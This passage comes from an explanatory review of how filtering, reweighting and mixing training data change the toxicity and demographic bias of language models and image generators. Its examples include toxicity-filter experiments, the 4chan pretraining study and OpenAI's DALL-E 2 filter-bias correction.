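Counting tokens would not detect this kind of amplification. Mathematics made up an eighth of the corpus throughout, so its amplification factor was 1, yet it had much more influence on the model. An auditor would therefore need the error weights as well as the corpus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may change the influence of biases and harmful content in the data, and that they did not test for this.

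In *ToReMi*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) weighted training errors by topic. They grouped similar documents with a clustering algorithm and had a language model label the groups. Every 100 training steps, they compared each topic's average loss with the average across topics. For the first 4,000 steps, they raised the weights of topics with above-average loss, reasoning that the model still had much to learn from them. After that, they lowered the weights of topics with above-average loss, reasoning that text that was still hard to predict was probably noisy. Weights could range from 0.1 to 5, so an error on one topic could count 50 times as much as an error on another.

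To test the method, the researchers scrambled the letters in all the documents labelled "Technology". The full method then had the best average score on language tests, which suggests that it limited the damage from the scrambled text. But if one of the topics were experimental poetry, the same rule might treat it as noise because it is also hard to predict. On unscrambled data, the method improved some scores and lowered others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it may have reduced the model's exposure to text that was difficult but informative. They used a model with only 124 million parameters and measured loss and benchmark scores, not how the model treated different topics in its own writing.

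### Safety and bias as targets

The evaluations in *DoReMi*, *RegMix* and *ToReMi*, and those by Wettig and colleagues, likewise focus on loss and task performance. Xie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DoReMi could make models fairer because it gives more weight to domains where the model does badly. It would not help a minority group whose writing is scattered across large domains, because it compares only domain averages. Liu and colleagues warn that optimised mixtures could underrepresent some domains and lead to biased results.

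*MixtureVitae* (2025) measured the safety of models trained on four corpora with the same procedure and the same budget of 300 billion tokens. The table shows how often a classifier labeled the models' responses to three sets of prompts as toxic or unsafe, so lower figures are better.

| Prompts | MixtureVitae | Comma | Common Corpus (English) | Nemotron-HQ-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 8.1% | 9.0% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
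| Do-Not-Answer | 28.2% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| AdvBench | 86.9% | 92.1% | 70.6% | 85.8% |

The choice of corpus clearly mattered, but no corpus was safest on all three tests. MixtureVitae did best on ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language about groups, and worst on Do-Not-Answer, which consists of requests a model should refuse. The result of a search for safer domain weights would therefore depend on the chosen test, as it would in a search for better exam scores. The corpora also differ in their sources and processing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of domain weights.

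*AutoMixAlign* (2025) makes safety part of the objective in post-training. It adjusts the balance between datasets that teach different skills, including one that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. In its experiments, training only on the helpfulness data raised a model's instruction-following score from 8.6 to 17.6 but lowered its ToxiGen score, where higher is safer, from 51.6 to 36.1. Combining the helpfulness and safety data in the standard way raised the ToxiGen score to almost 100 but lowered the instruction-following score to 6.9. Giving the two goals equal weight avoided most of this trade-off and worked about as well as the paper's automatic method.

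## Do language models reproduce the shift?

If a model learns its probabilities from a corpus, changing the balance of the corpus should change what the model writes. The direct test is to train pairs of models that differ only in the filtering or weighting of their data, and compare their output. This is expensive, and few researchers have done it. The two main experiments, from 2021 and 2023, used base models with about 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Since 2025, researchers have mostly studied whether the differences survive post-training.

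Nearly all of these studies concern toxic text, partly because software can score it cheaply.

### Removing toxic text

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They started from the Pile and from a version of C4 without the word list, and changed one thing at a time: the year of the web snapshot, the filter or the set of domains. Each model trained on about 185 billion tokens, however much text the filter had removed.

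The toxicity experiments used the Perspective API to score every document and removed those above cut-offs ranging from 0.95 (lenient) to 0.3 (strict). They also included a model trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

To measure toxic output, they then gave each model the openings of web texts from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. A prompt counted as producing toxic output if at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and tested how well it classified new ones. They also trained the models to answer questions and tested them on 27 datasets. The table shows the results for C4. Its last two columns give the change from the unfiltered model.

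| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | – | – |
| Cut-off 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Cut-off 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Cut-off 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
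| Inverse | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Toxic output fell steadily as the filter became stricter, and rose when the filter removed harmless text. Stricter filtering of the Pile also reduced toxic output overall. A pattern this regular is very unlikely to be due to chance, so in this case the models reproduced the shift in the corpus.

Toxicity fell less in the models' output than in their training data. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.3, yet a fifth of the harmless prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. A long document can have a low overall score and still contain a few hostile sentences, and a model can also combine ordinary words into an insult.

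This experiment used Perspective both to choose the training data and to grade the output, so a model might learn to avoid whatever Perspective flags without becoming much less offensive to people. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had already checked this with human raters. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, using cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The share of harmless prompts that led to toxic output fell from 44% without the extra filtering to 28%, 20% and 17%. The human raters agreed that filtering made the output less toxic.

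Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human raters found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the filtering became stricter. After strong filtering, most of the flagged continuations were false alarms.

Many of these false alarms mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged continuations from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered model. The total number of flagged continuations had fallen sharply, so the ones that Perspective flags because of a word like "gay" made up a larger share of those left. The increase therefore does not mean that the model wrote about gay people seven times as often. Filtering a corpus can amplify its themes in the same way. One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations containing the word and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false alarms and the rest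 unclear.

### What the filtered models could no longer do

In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the models that wrote the least toxic text were also the worst at recognising toxicity. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to moderate a forum. The inverse filter gave the best recognition scores on C4, and the researchers recommend it for models used for such work.

The fall in question-answering scores is harder to explain, since few of the questions concern toxicity. The researchers suggest that the models may have had less text to learn from, but this probably explains only a small part of the fall. Training on 185 billion tokens takes about one and a half passes over the remaining 61% of C4, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that even four passes do a model little harm. The inverse filter also removed text, 8% of it, yet the average score went up.

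The filter may instead have removed text that was useful for other reasons. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average and had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity. In the Pile, books had 3.5 times the average toxicity and nearly twice the average quality score. Novels contain swearing, violence and sex, but also long stretches of careful prose, and a filter that works on whole documents removes both.

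### Text by and about minority groups

Audits of C4 found that harm filters remove text about some groups at higher rates than others, but they did not test whether this makes models worse. Welbl and colleagues tested this by measuring loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. They also measured loss on tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model had classified as African American or White-aligned English.

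Filtering increased the loss on every kind of text, but by different amounts. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actors and actresses almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, while the filtered model did worse on actresses than on actors. The unfiltered model also did better on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on those about European Americans (3.68), but filtering increased the loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group. The filter therefore introduced new weaknesses as well as exaggerating existing ones.

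The unfiltered model's loss was already higher on African American English tweets (5.53) than on White-aligned ones (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. This is probably partly because Perspective flagged 27.9% of the first group as toxic and 15.4% of the second. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same pattern for this dialect and for text that mentions minority identities, and traced it to biased labels in the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers in that study also rated the detoxified models' continuations of African American English as worse.

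These results are the best evidence that uneven filtering of a corpus leads to uneven performance in a model. However, Welbl and colleagues did not count how much text about each group their filters removed, so they could not show that the groups that had the most text removed also had the largest increases in loss. They also did not train a model on a random 22% of C4, which would have shown how much of the increase came from training on less text.

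As with domain weights, a low loss does not show how often a model will write about a subject. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that screens a model's output. If the filter always lets through at least a fraction ε of what it would like to block, then screening a document of n tokens can increase the loss per token by no more than:

−ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter lets through only one in 100 million passages that mention an actress. The model would almost never mention an actress, but its loss on a 100-token passage would barely rise, by at most 18.4/100, or about 0.18 per token. The proof does not cover filters applied to training data, but the researchers think a similar problem applies there. A small gap in loss is therefore only weak evidence that there is no bias, although a large gap is good evidence of bias.

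### Quality filters and toxic output

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on C4 after applying the quality filter that Google used for its PaLM model. The filter favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. The researchers combined the two measures of toxic output in the table above with the rate of toxic responses to prompts about gender, race and religion. The resulting score is close to the average percentage change in these measures from the unfiltered model.

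Quality filtering raised this score by 7% to 11%, depending on the cut-off, and the inverse filter, which removed the best-rated 27% of the text, raised it by 9.7%. If quality filtering amplified toxic text because such text tends to be well written, the inverse filter should have lowered the score.

Both results could be right if toxic text is concentrated among pages of medium quality, because removing either spam from the bottom or encyclopedia articles from the top would then increase its share. The researchers did not report where in the quality range the toxic text lies, but they found that high-quality and low-quality documents contained similar amounts of it overall.

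The results may also exaggerate the effect. The paper reports two different sets of figures for the unfiltered C4 model and does not explain the difference. The rate of toxic responses to the prompts about identity is 3.9% in the toxicity experiments and 3.4% in the quality experiments. With the figures from the toxicity experiments as the baseline, the quality filters raise toxic output by about 3% to 6%, and the inverse filter by about 4%. All the increases remain, but they are roughly half as large.

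### Does even amplification explain the effect of removing Wikipedia?

In other experiments, Longpre and colleagues removed one domain at a time from the Pile. Removing Wikipedia, only about 2% of the data, raised the toxic-output score by 4.2%. Removing books lowered it by 6.2%. The Wikipedia result could be amplification, since removing a very clean source increases the share of everything else, including the toxic text.

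The share formula can test this. Removing 2.1% of a corpus multiplies every other share by 1/0.979, an increase of 2.1%. The table compares this increase with the measured effect for six of the nine domains. It also includes a better prediction that accounts for the removed text's toxicity, using the average that Longpre and colleagues report for each domain, such as 0.6 times the Pile's average for Wikipedia and 3.5 times for books. The predictions are rough because those averages weight short and long documents equally.

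| Domain removed | Share of the Pile | Increase in every other share | Predicted change in the corpus's average toxicity | Measured change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 2.1% | +1% | +4.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | 7.4% | −16% | −6.2% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | 7.4% | 0% | −5.2% |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | 18% | +7% | −0.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | 24% | +3% | +0.6% |
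| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 37% | +1% | −2.1% |

Uniform amplification of the remaining text explains the results poorly. Removing code and mathematics increased the share of everything else by 24%, more than ten times as much as removing Wikipedia did, yet toxic output barely changed. The same is true of removing biomedical papers, which are also cleaner than average. If diluting toxic text with clean text kept toxic output low, removing these sources should have had a much larger effect than removing Wikipedia.

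The prediction based on average toxicity is correct about the direction of the shift for books. Books are by far the most toxic domain, so removing them directly takes out a lot of toxic text, and amplifying the rest hardly matters. The prediction is of little use for the other domains.

Chance could account for some of the Wikipedia result. The researchers trained only one model per domain because each run was expensive, so they could not measure how much the score varies between runs on the same data. They report 95% confidence intervals for only one of the three measures, the rate of toxic responses to prompts about identity. That rate was 4.6% (±0.7 points) for the model trained on the full Pile and 4.8% (±0.6) for the one trained without Wikipedia, so the intervals overlap almost completely. The interval for the model trained without books, 4.0% (±0.8), also overlaps with the full model's.

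Other figures in the paper suggest that the noise is considerable. Removing the social domain, which is about 1% of the Pile, cut toxic output on toxic prompts from 88.9% to 85.4% for no obvious reason. The two sets of figures for the unfiltered C4 model differ by the equivalent of about 4.5% on the combined score, more than the effect of removing Wikipedia.

One result suggests that the Wikipedia effect might be real. The effect came mostly from harmless prompts, where toxic output rose from 45.4% to 49.4% when Wikipedia was removed. It did not exceed 47.2% after any of the other eight removals.

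If so, the most likely explanation is that Wikipedia balances other text on particular subjects. Wikipedia may be 2% of the Pile, but it could easily be 20% of the calm, factual writing about, say, religious minorities. Removing it would then change the mix of text on that subject far more than it changes the corpus as a whole. Code and biomedical papers contain very little such text, which would explain why removing them had no effect. This is still amplification, but it is uneven and occurs among texts similar to the prompt. It also fits the hypothesis of Mohri and colleagues that a model weights its training examples by their similarity to the context.

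Wikipedia's neutral tone is another possible explanation. A model trained on less text in that tone may be less likely to use it when continuing a harmless opening. A toxic prompt already sets a different tone, so removing Wikipedia should matter less there. Toxic output on toxic prompts did stay almost the same (88.9% with Wikipedia and 89.0% without).

To separate these explanations, a researcher could train several models on the full Pile to measure how much toxic output varies between runs, then train several more with Wikipedia's articles rewritten as chatty blog posts. If toxic output rose with the rewritten articles, Wikipedia's neutral style had been keeping it down. If it stayed the same, the facts and subjects were enough to keep it down.

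### Adding toxic text on purpose

All of these experiments tested base models or models trained further for a narrow task. A developer who plans to turn a base model into an assistant may care more about how easily post-training can correct the model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some toxic text in pretraining makes this correction easier.

They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. This avoids a problem with filtering experiments, where removing toxic text may also leave the model with less text overall. The runs used between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, with two models trained for each mixture.

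Their reasoning concerns how a model represents ideas internally. A network can represent an idea as a direction in the space of its internal activity, but it has more ideas to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions end up close together. The researchers define the entanglement of an idea i as its greatest overlap with any other idea j:

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

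Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 if the idea's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps with informal speech, for example, suppressing one will also suppress the other. In a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

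For the language models, the researchers used a slightly different measure, based on how easily a simple classifier could separate toxic from harmless text using the model's internal activity. They trained one classifier on each attention head, a component that moves information between words, using 8,960 labelled sentences. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the model trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), but the 4chan model had more heads whose classifiers were very accurate.

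They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was to add an instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, which shifts the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. They also tried two common forms of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text on two sets of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is less toxic.

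| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

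The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, as expected from the earlier experiments, but less toxic with each of the treatments. The difference was large with DPO and small with supervised fine-tuning. With steering, it was largest at around 10% 4chan text. Larger amounts made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one.

Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so the less toxic model was also worse at predicting text. A fairer comparison is between the clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering, which had almost the same loss. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). DPO is better evidence for the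 researchers' claim, because its two models had nearly equal losses (2.71 and 2.73).

The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. Without steering, about 80% of the attacks succeeded on each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, but with so few prompts, this gap could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume that removing bad data leads to better models. That seems right, but it doesn't mean developers should stop filtering. The models in the study were very small and trained on little text, and C4 is unusually clean, so 0% 4chan is an extreme starting point. An ordinary web crawl may still contain enough toxic text after moderate filtering for a model to represent toxicity well. There appears to be no published replication with larger models,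 which have more internal dimensions and may represent ideas with less overlap.

Developers may also be able to teach a model about toxic text without letting it imitate that text freely. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combine filtering with 100 billion tokens of synthetic text that puts harmful web material into a safer context. They also tag harmful passages during pretraining so that the model can be steered away from them later. This treatment could preserve the share of a corpus that is about hate speech while changing how the text portrays it.

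### When does output follow the corpus?

A base model's output reflects a change in the corpus most clearly when the change is large and affects text similar to the prompt. The changes to toxic text in the filtering and 4chan experiments meet both conditions, and output became less toxic when researchers removed such text and more toxic when they added it.

A domain's label is a poor guide to what removing it will change. When Longpre and colleagues removed the academic domain, which makes up 13% of the Pile, scores on academic questions rose by 2.2%. When they removed Common Crawl, those scores fell by 5.9%. School science and general knowledge appear all over the web, so the remaining data still covered them without the academic papers.

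Small models can also fail to reproduce a shift that larger ones reproduce. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and tested them on tasks tied to particular years, such as identifying which newspaper had published an article. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, each year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average. For models with 20 million parameters, the average drop was 0.08 points, with no consistent pattern.

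The effect of the snapshot's year persisted even after the researchers trained each model further on examples from the right year. In a more recent experiment, the effect of a change in pretraining data also survived the kind of post-training used for assistants. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either ordinary web text or text about safety. Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The models trained on safety text showed less erosion in their refusals of harmful requests on all three sets of prompts. On one set, their erosion score was 35.7, compared with 51.2 for the others.

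The safety text was only 219 million tokens, so the models had seen it more than twice. The researchers therefore trained another version that saw the text only once, and it kept most of the benefit. They also repeated each comparison with three random seeds, and on that set of prompts the gap was about ten times the variation between seeds.

Post-training preserved the difference between models in this experiment but reversed it in the 4chan experiment. Both results are compatible with the idea that the effect of post-training depends on what a model learned in pretraining. Text about safety gave the models examples of the behaviour that post-training was meant to teach. The 4chan posts were examples of the behaviour it was meant to remove, and seem to have made that behaviour easier to isolate. A developer therefore can't predict an assistant's behaviour from the corpus alone, or even from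 tests of the base model.

In all of these experiments, researchers removed or added text deliberately. None of them counted a theme that a filter had amplified by accident and then checked whether the model wrote about it more often. The correlation between the political content of corpora and the stances of models does not settle this either, because the corpora were so similar. Closer tests come from paired image models and from language models trained without AI discourse.

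## What did filtering do to image generators?

An image generator learns from captioned pictures to produce new pictures that match a written prompt, and it has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. A language model can write several sentences about a chief executive without mentioning gender, but a picture of one usually shows someone who looks like a man or a woman, so a shift in the training data is easier to notice. In 2022, OpenAI reported that filtering had caused such a shift in the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and that the shift had carried over into a model's output. OpenAI partly corrected it.

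### DALL-E 2's filters

OpenAI wanted to keep graphic violence and sexual content out of a training set of hundreds of millions of captioned images. For each category, it wrote a definition, collected a few hundred examples of images that did and did not fit, and trained a classifier. To reduce false alarms, people then checked images a classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To find harmful images a classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful images they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones.

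OpenAI set the final cut-offs to catch as many unwanted images as possible, even if that meant removing many acceptable ones. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model new things later but can't easily make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two models based on GLIDE, its earlier image generator. It used identical settings for both, but trained one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered dataset. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent imagery on request, as intended, but it was also more biased towards certain groups. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

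OpenAI suggested two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers themselves may also have been biased. OpenAI did not report how much each cause contributed. The same two explanations apply to harm filters for text.

The filters used only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions to measure the shift separately. It counted a handful of words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14%, and the frequency of "man" fell by 6%.

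### A small shift in captions and a large one in pictures

The change in caption counts is too small to explain the pictures of chief executives by itself. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 8.5% (0.86/0.94 ≈ 0.915). For a subject with three men for every woman, the same change would raise men's share from 75% to about 77%.

The shift may have been much larger among pictures similar to the prompt. A filter that removes 5% of a dataset can still remove most of the pictures of women within one subject, but OpenAI did not publish counts for captions about chief executives. GLIDE's use of guidance, a technique that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but vary less, could also have exaggerated the shift. With guidance, a majority in the training data can become nearly all of the output.

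The size of the effect is also uncertain because OpenAI gave no percentages for the "a ceo" pictures and compared only one model of each kind.

### Density-ratio weighting

OpenAI wanted to restore the original balance without putting the removed images back. Its example was a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so the remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. A model trained on them would probably produce too many cats. Doubling the weight of the model's errors on dogs fixes this, because it has the same effect as showing the model every dog twice.

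The general rule is to weight each kind of image by how common it was before filtering, relative to how common it is afterwards:

weight = share before filtering / share after filtering

Multiplying each kind's share after filtering by this weight gives its share before filtering, which restores its original influence on training. The weight equals 1 divided by the amplification factor. Dogs get a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and cats get (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75, the same two-to-one ratio as in OpenAI's example.

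With real images, nobody has a complete list of the affected kinds or their shares. OpenAI therefore adapted a method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, which estimates the weights with a classifier. The classifier trains on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and learns to guess which dataset an image came from. If it is as accurate as possible, its estimate for an image x is:

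P(unfiltered | x) = p_unfiltered(x) / (p_unfiltered(x) + p_filtered(x))

Here p(x) is how common such an image is in each dataset. The probability that the image came from the filtered dataset has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves the ratio needed for the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, because that kind of image was four times as common before filtering. The dogs have a probability of 0.6, so their weight is again 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

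### Why the classifier must be weak

Reweighting would have no effect if the classifier perfectly predicted which images the filter removes. Every remaining image is in both datasets, but it makes up a slightly larger share of the filtered one, which is 5% smaller. The classifier would therefore give every remaining image the same weight, 0.95, and the balance among them would not change.

The classifier is useful only if it can detect that an image shows a dog but can't predict whether the filter would have removed that particular image. OpenAI used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that adds up weighted features of an image. The features came from a small version of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common form so that software can compare them.

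A weak classifier can also make reweighting too coarse. If a filter removes many beach photographs of women but no office photographs, a classifier that can recognise women but not settings would raise the weight of all the surviving photographs of women, including those in offices. The total for women might return to its original level, but a keyword count for "woman" would not reveal that there were now too many women in offices and too few on beaches.

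Reweighting cannot restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely. Choi and colleagues assume that every kind of image in one dataset also occurs in the other. If the filter removes every picture of a dog, there are none left to weight, and the formula would divide by zero. If only one in a thousand survives, the model would have to learn about dogs from a few pictures with very large weights. Choi and colleagues note that uneven weights can make training noisier, although this did not happen in their experiments.

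### What the correction achieved

OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new image weights. On the biased examples OpenAI had already found, the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered model. OpenAI also counted the caption words again, counting each one in proportion to its image's weight.

| Word in caption | Reduction after filtering | Reduction after filtering and reweighting |
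|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 14% | about 1% |
| "man" | 6% | about −1% (a slight increase) |

OpenAI's post lists the two words in the opposite order when it gives the corrected figures, but readers can match each figure to its word using the earlier figures beside them. Reweighting also reduced the change for most of the other words OpenAI checked.

The post does not report whether reweighting increased explicit output. This would be worth testing because reweighting gives the largest weights to the surviving images that most resemble the removed ones.

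The method also kept any bias that existed before filtering. The unfiltered model already produced more men than women for "a ceo", and OpenAI aimed only to return to that level. Choi and colleagues instead reweighted a large, biased dataset to match a smaller reference dataset that had the balance they wanted. In tests on celebrity faces, this reduced bias by up to 34.6% on average compared with simpler methods, so much of the bias remained.

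OpenAI later addressed the original bias separately, with a technique announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The technique was for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender, and OpenAI applied it to the whole system rather than the training data. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely with the technique to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

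OpenAI also deleted near-duplicate images from DALL-E 2's training data to stop the model from copying training pictures. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the harm filters did. Human evaluators slightly preferred a model trained on the deduplicated data. OpenAI did not report keyword counts for this step, so its effect on the balance of groups is unknown.

### Later models with looser filters

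For its next image generator, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower filters for important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The company says this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

The card gives no figures for this improvement and does not compare paired models. It also reports that DALL-E 3 tended by default to depict people who looked white, female and young, and describes these biases as similar to DALL-E 2's. A model can depict women more often in general pictures of people and men more often in pictures of executives, so this default need not conflict with the result for "a ceo". OpenAI responded to these biases by having ChatGPT, which writes the detailed prompts for DALL-E 3, specify more diverse people.

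An early version of DALL-E 3 also sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from harmless prompts. OpenAI did not attribute this to the looser filters. It added a classifier to check the pictures and a method for steering new attempts away from such content, and reports that the problem fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke it. Making these checks strict does not change the balance of the training data, but they can still block more pictures of some groups than of others.

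Stability AI had a similar experience with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the adult-content filter for version 2.0 had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter to reduce false alarms and trained the model further. It then reported better anatomy and hands, though the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

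Removing one subject can also change how a model depicts related ones. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues found in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) that removing pictures of children from the training data affected how models depicted playgrounds and mothers.

### Filters for captions and beauty

Quality filters for images can also shift the balance between men and women, in either direction. A common filter uses CLIP to measure how well each caption matches its image. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million captioned images and kept the best-matching 30%. They examined about 11,000 images in which face-recognition software had found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these images as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's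 share fell from about 41% to 38%.

The captions gave a different impression, because the filter kept 61% of the images whose captions contained "woman" or "women", twice the overall rate. This is partly because it favours English, keeping 48% of images with English captions. A developer who counted only those words would have concluded that the filter increased the share of images showing women, so caption counts like OpenAI's are best checked against the pictures.

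*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that scores how attractive images are. Stability AI used images selected by this program to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Captions that mentioned women were more common among the highest-scoring images than among lower-scoring ones, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. In a collection of mostly modern art, 47% of the cityscapes scored at least 6, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. The program was trained on ratings that came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

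Neither audit involved training models on the filtered and unfiltered data, so the audits show how filters changed the data but not how much the filters changed the pictures a model produces.

### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

An image generator might seem to exaggerate a bias in its data even when it reproduces the relevant part of the data quite closely. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested this with Stable Diffusion in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They use "bias amplification" to mean the difference between a model and its training data, not between a corpus before and after filtering.

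They studied 62 occupations, using four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and generating 500 pictures per prompt for each occupation. They compared these with training images whose captions named the same occupation, and used CLIP to classify the people as men or women. For each occupation, they calculated:

bias amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images. If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% in the generated pictures, the amplification is (50 − 10) − (50 − 25) = 15 percentage points. The table shows how the average amplification changed as the researchers made the comparison fairer.

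| Comparison | Average bias amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The first comparison was misleading because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A caption that says just "mechanic", as the test prompts did, is therefore more likely to accompany a picture of a man. Other words had different meanings in the two sets. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company or of a basketball team, but the model usually generated pictures of a country's leader.

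The 0.68 figure slightly understates the amplification because many of the captions used as prompts specified a gender. Using only captions that did not specify one raised the average to 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained in the fairer comparisons with the original prompts, especially for "A portrait photo of", so the mismatch does not explain all of it.

These results do not undermine OpenAI's comparison of its two GLIDE models, because both received the same prompts. But they suggest a better way to predict a filter's effect. OpenAI could have counted the men and women in pictures whose captions mentioned a chief executive without stating a gender, instead of counting the words "woman" and "man" across the whole dataset.

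### Removing every image labelled unsafe

Filtering can also fail to eliminate the content it targets, even when the filter removes every example it recognises. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with 1.2 billion parameters on datasets containing different shares of unsafe images. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons and disasters. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from prompts designed to produce unsafe content. A classifier judged the images.

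| Training images | Unsafe share | Number unsafe | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% |

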